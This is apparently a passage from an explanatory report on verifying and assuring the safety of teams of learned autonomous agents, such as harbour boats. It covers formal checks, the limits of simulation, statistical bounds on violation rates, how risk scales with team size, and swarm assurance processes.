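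Hosseini and colleagues also tested teams of two and four agents in a task where the agents had to reach landmarks without colliding. Each agent had a network with two layers of eight units. The researchers checked whether one agent would reach a landmark and whether it would stay there, over up to nine time steps, but they did not check for collisions. The time needed for these checks grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. A five-minute rescue mission with one decision per second has 300 steps. The researchers also proved that no general method can settle every question about what such networks will do over an unlimited time.

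Marzari and colleagues describe verifying teams as an open challenge. One approach is to check each agent separately and call the team unsafe if any agent fails, which avoids examining every combination of the agents' situations. But separate checks can miss a collision between two boats with opposite passing conventions. Each boat's turn would avoid a vessel that held its course, but when both turn, they move into each other's path. To rule this out, the designer must either check the boats together or prove that each is safe whatever the other does within stated limits.

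### From simulation to the water

Both bounds and proofs depend on the conditions in which the boats operate. If some of the tested conditions are up to ten times more common in the harbour than they were in the simulator, the bound on the violation rate becomes at most ten times higher. Conditions that the simulator left out have a much larger effect. If a fraction q of real missions involve such conditions, the most that n clean simulated missions can establish is

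violation rate ≤ (1 − q) × 3/n + q

because every mission in the untested fraction might bring a violation. Suppose a team completes 3 million clean missions in a simulator without ferries, and a ferry appears in 1 per cent of its missions on the river. The bound is then about 1 per cent, and another billion missions in the same simulator would hardly lower it.

Measurements show that simulated physics can be quite inaccurate. Duarte and colleagues' evolved boats drifted twice as fast on the water near Lisbon as in simulation. The boats completed three runs as a group without colliding, but that result is compatible with collisions in up to 63 per cent of runs. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that the error in their model of a real drone was sometimes more than twice what their safety filter allowed for.

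Violation rates may differ much more. Close passes were far more common in Gonzalez and colleagues' river trials than in Paine and colleagues' simulations of similar protections, but the two studies also used different missions and definitions of a close pass.

A safety bound can become invalid when an agent's partners change, even if the simulator models the physics perfectly. For example, Cornelisse and Vinitsky's cars, trained by self-play, collided far more often among recorded human drivers than among copies of themselves.

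A harbour that tested four boats can't apply the result to eight, because adding boats also changes the risk. Four boats form 6 pairs and eight form 28, so if each pair had the same small chance of a violation, doubling the team would make a violation in a given mission almost five times as likely. Crowding could increase the risk further, because a boat that avoids one neighbour may move towards another.

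Proofs have the same problem. Marzari and colleagues note that most methods assume designers know how the environment behaves or can model it accurately, and they ask whether a guarantee should instead cover a range of possible environments. For the boats, that might mean proving they keep their distance in any current up to a stated speed. Harbour staff could then measure the current and keep the boats moored when it exceeded that speed.

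### Assurance for swarms

Someone has to combine these kinds of evidence into a case that the team is safe enough to use. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes a process for doing this for the emergent behaviour of robot swarms, meaning behaviour that arises from how the robots interact. According to *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), the process has six stages and adapts AMLAS, an existing process for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. Its guidance stresses that the safety specification should cover the swarm's emergent properties rather than focus on the behaviour of individual robots.

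This suits limits that no boat can satisfy alone, such as a maximum of three boats in a swimming zone. It also requires someone to state the limits explicitly, even if the fitness function left them out. Some rules, such as the duty to give way, apply to each boat individually, so a harbour would need to specify those as well.

*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* also discusses models that describe a swarm as a whole, which are particularly useful for large swarms. Such a model might track how many boats are searching, travelling or waiting, but not each boat's position. Software can use it to calculate the probability that too many boats will be travelling at once, but the model can't show whether two boats pass within 13 metres of each other. The paper criticises earlier work for not basing formal models on data from simulations. Doing so for the boats would mean measuring in simulation how often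 they switch activities and using those rates in the model.

An assurance process organises the evidence but doesn't reduce the amount needed. Ashmore warns that where software reliability can be measured, merely following a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. Harbour operators who will accept one violation per thousand missions should therefore ask for a record of at least 3,000 missions without a violation, run with the same boats and in the traffic those boats will meet.
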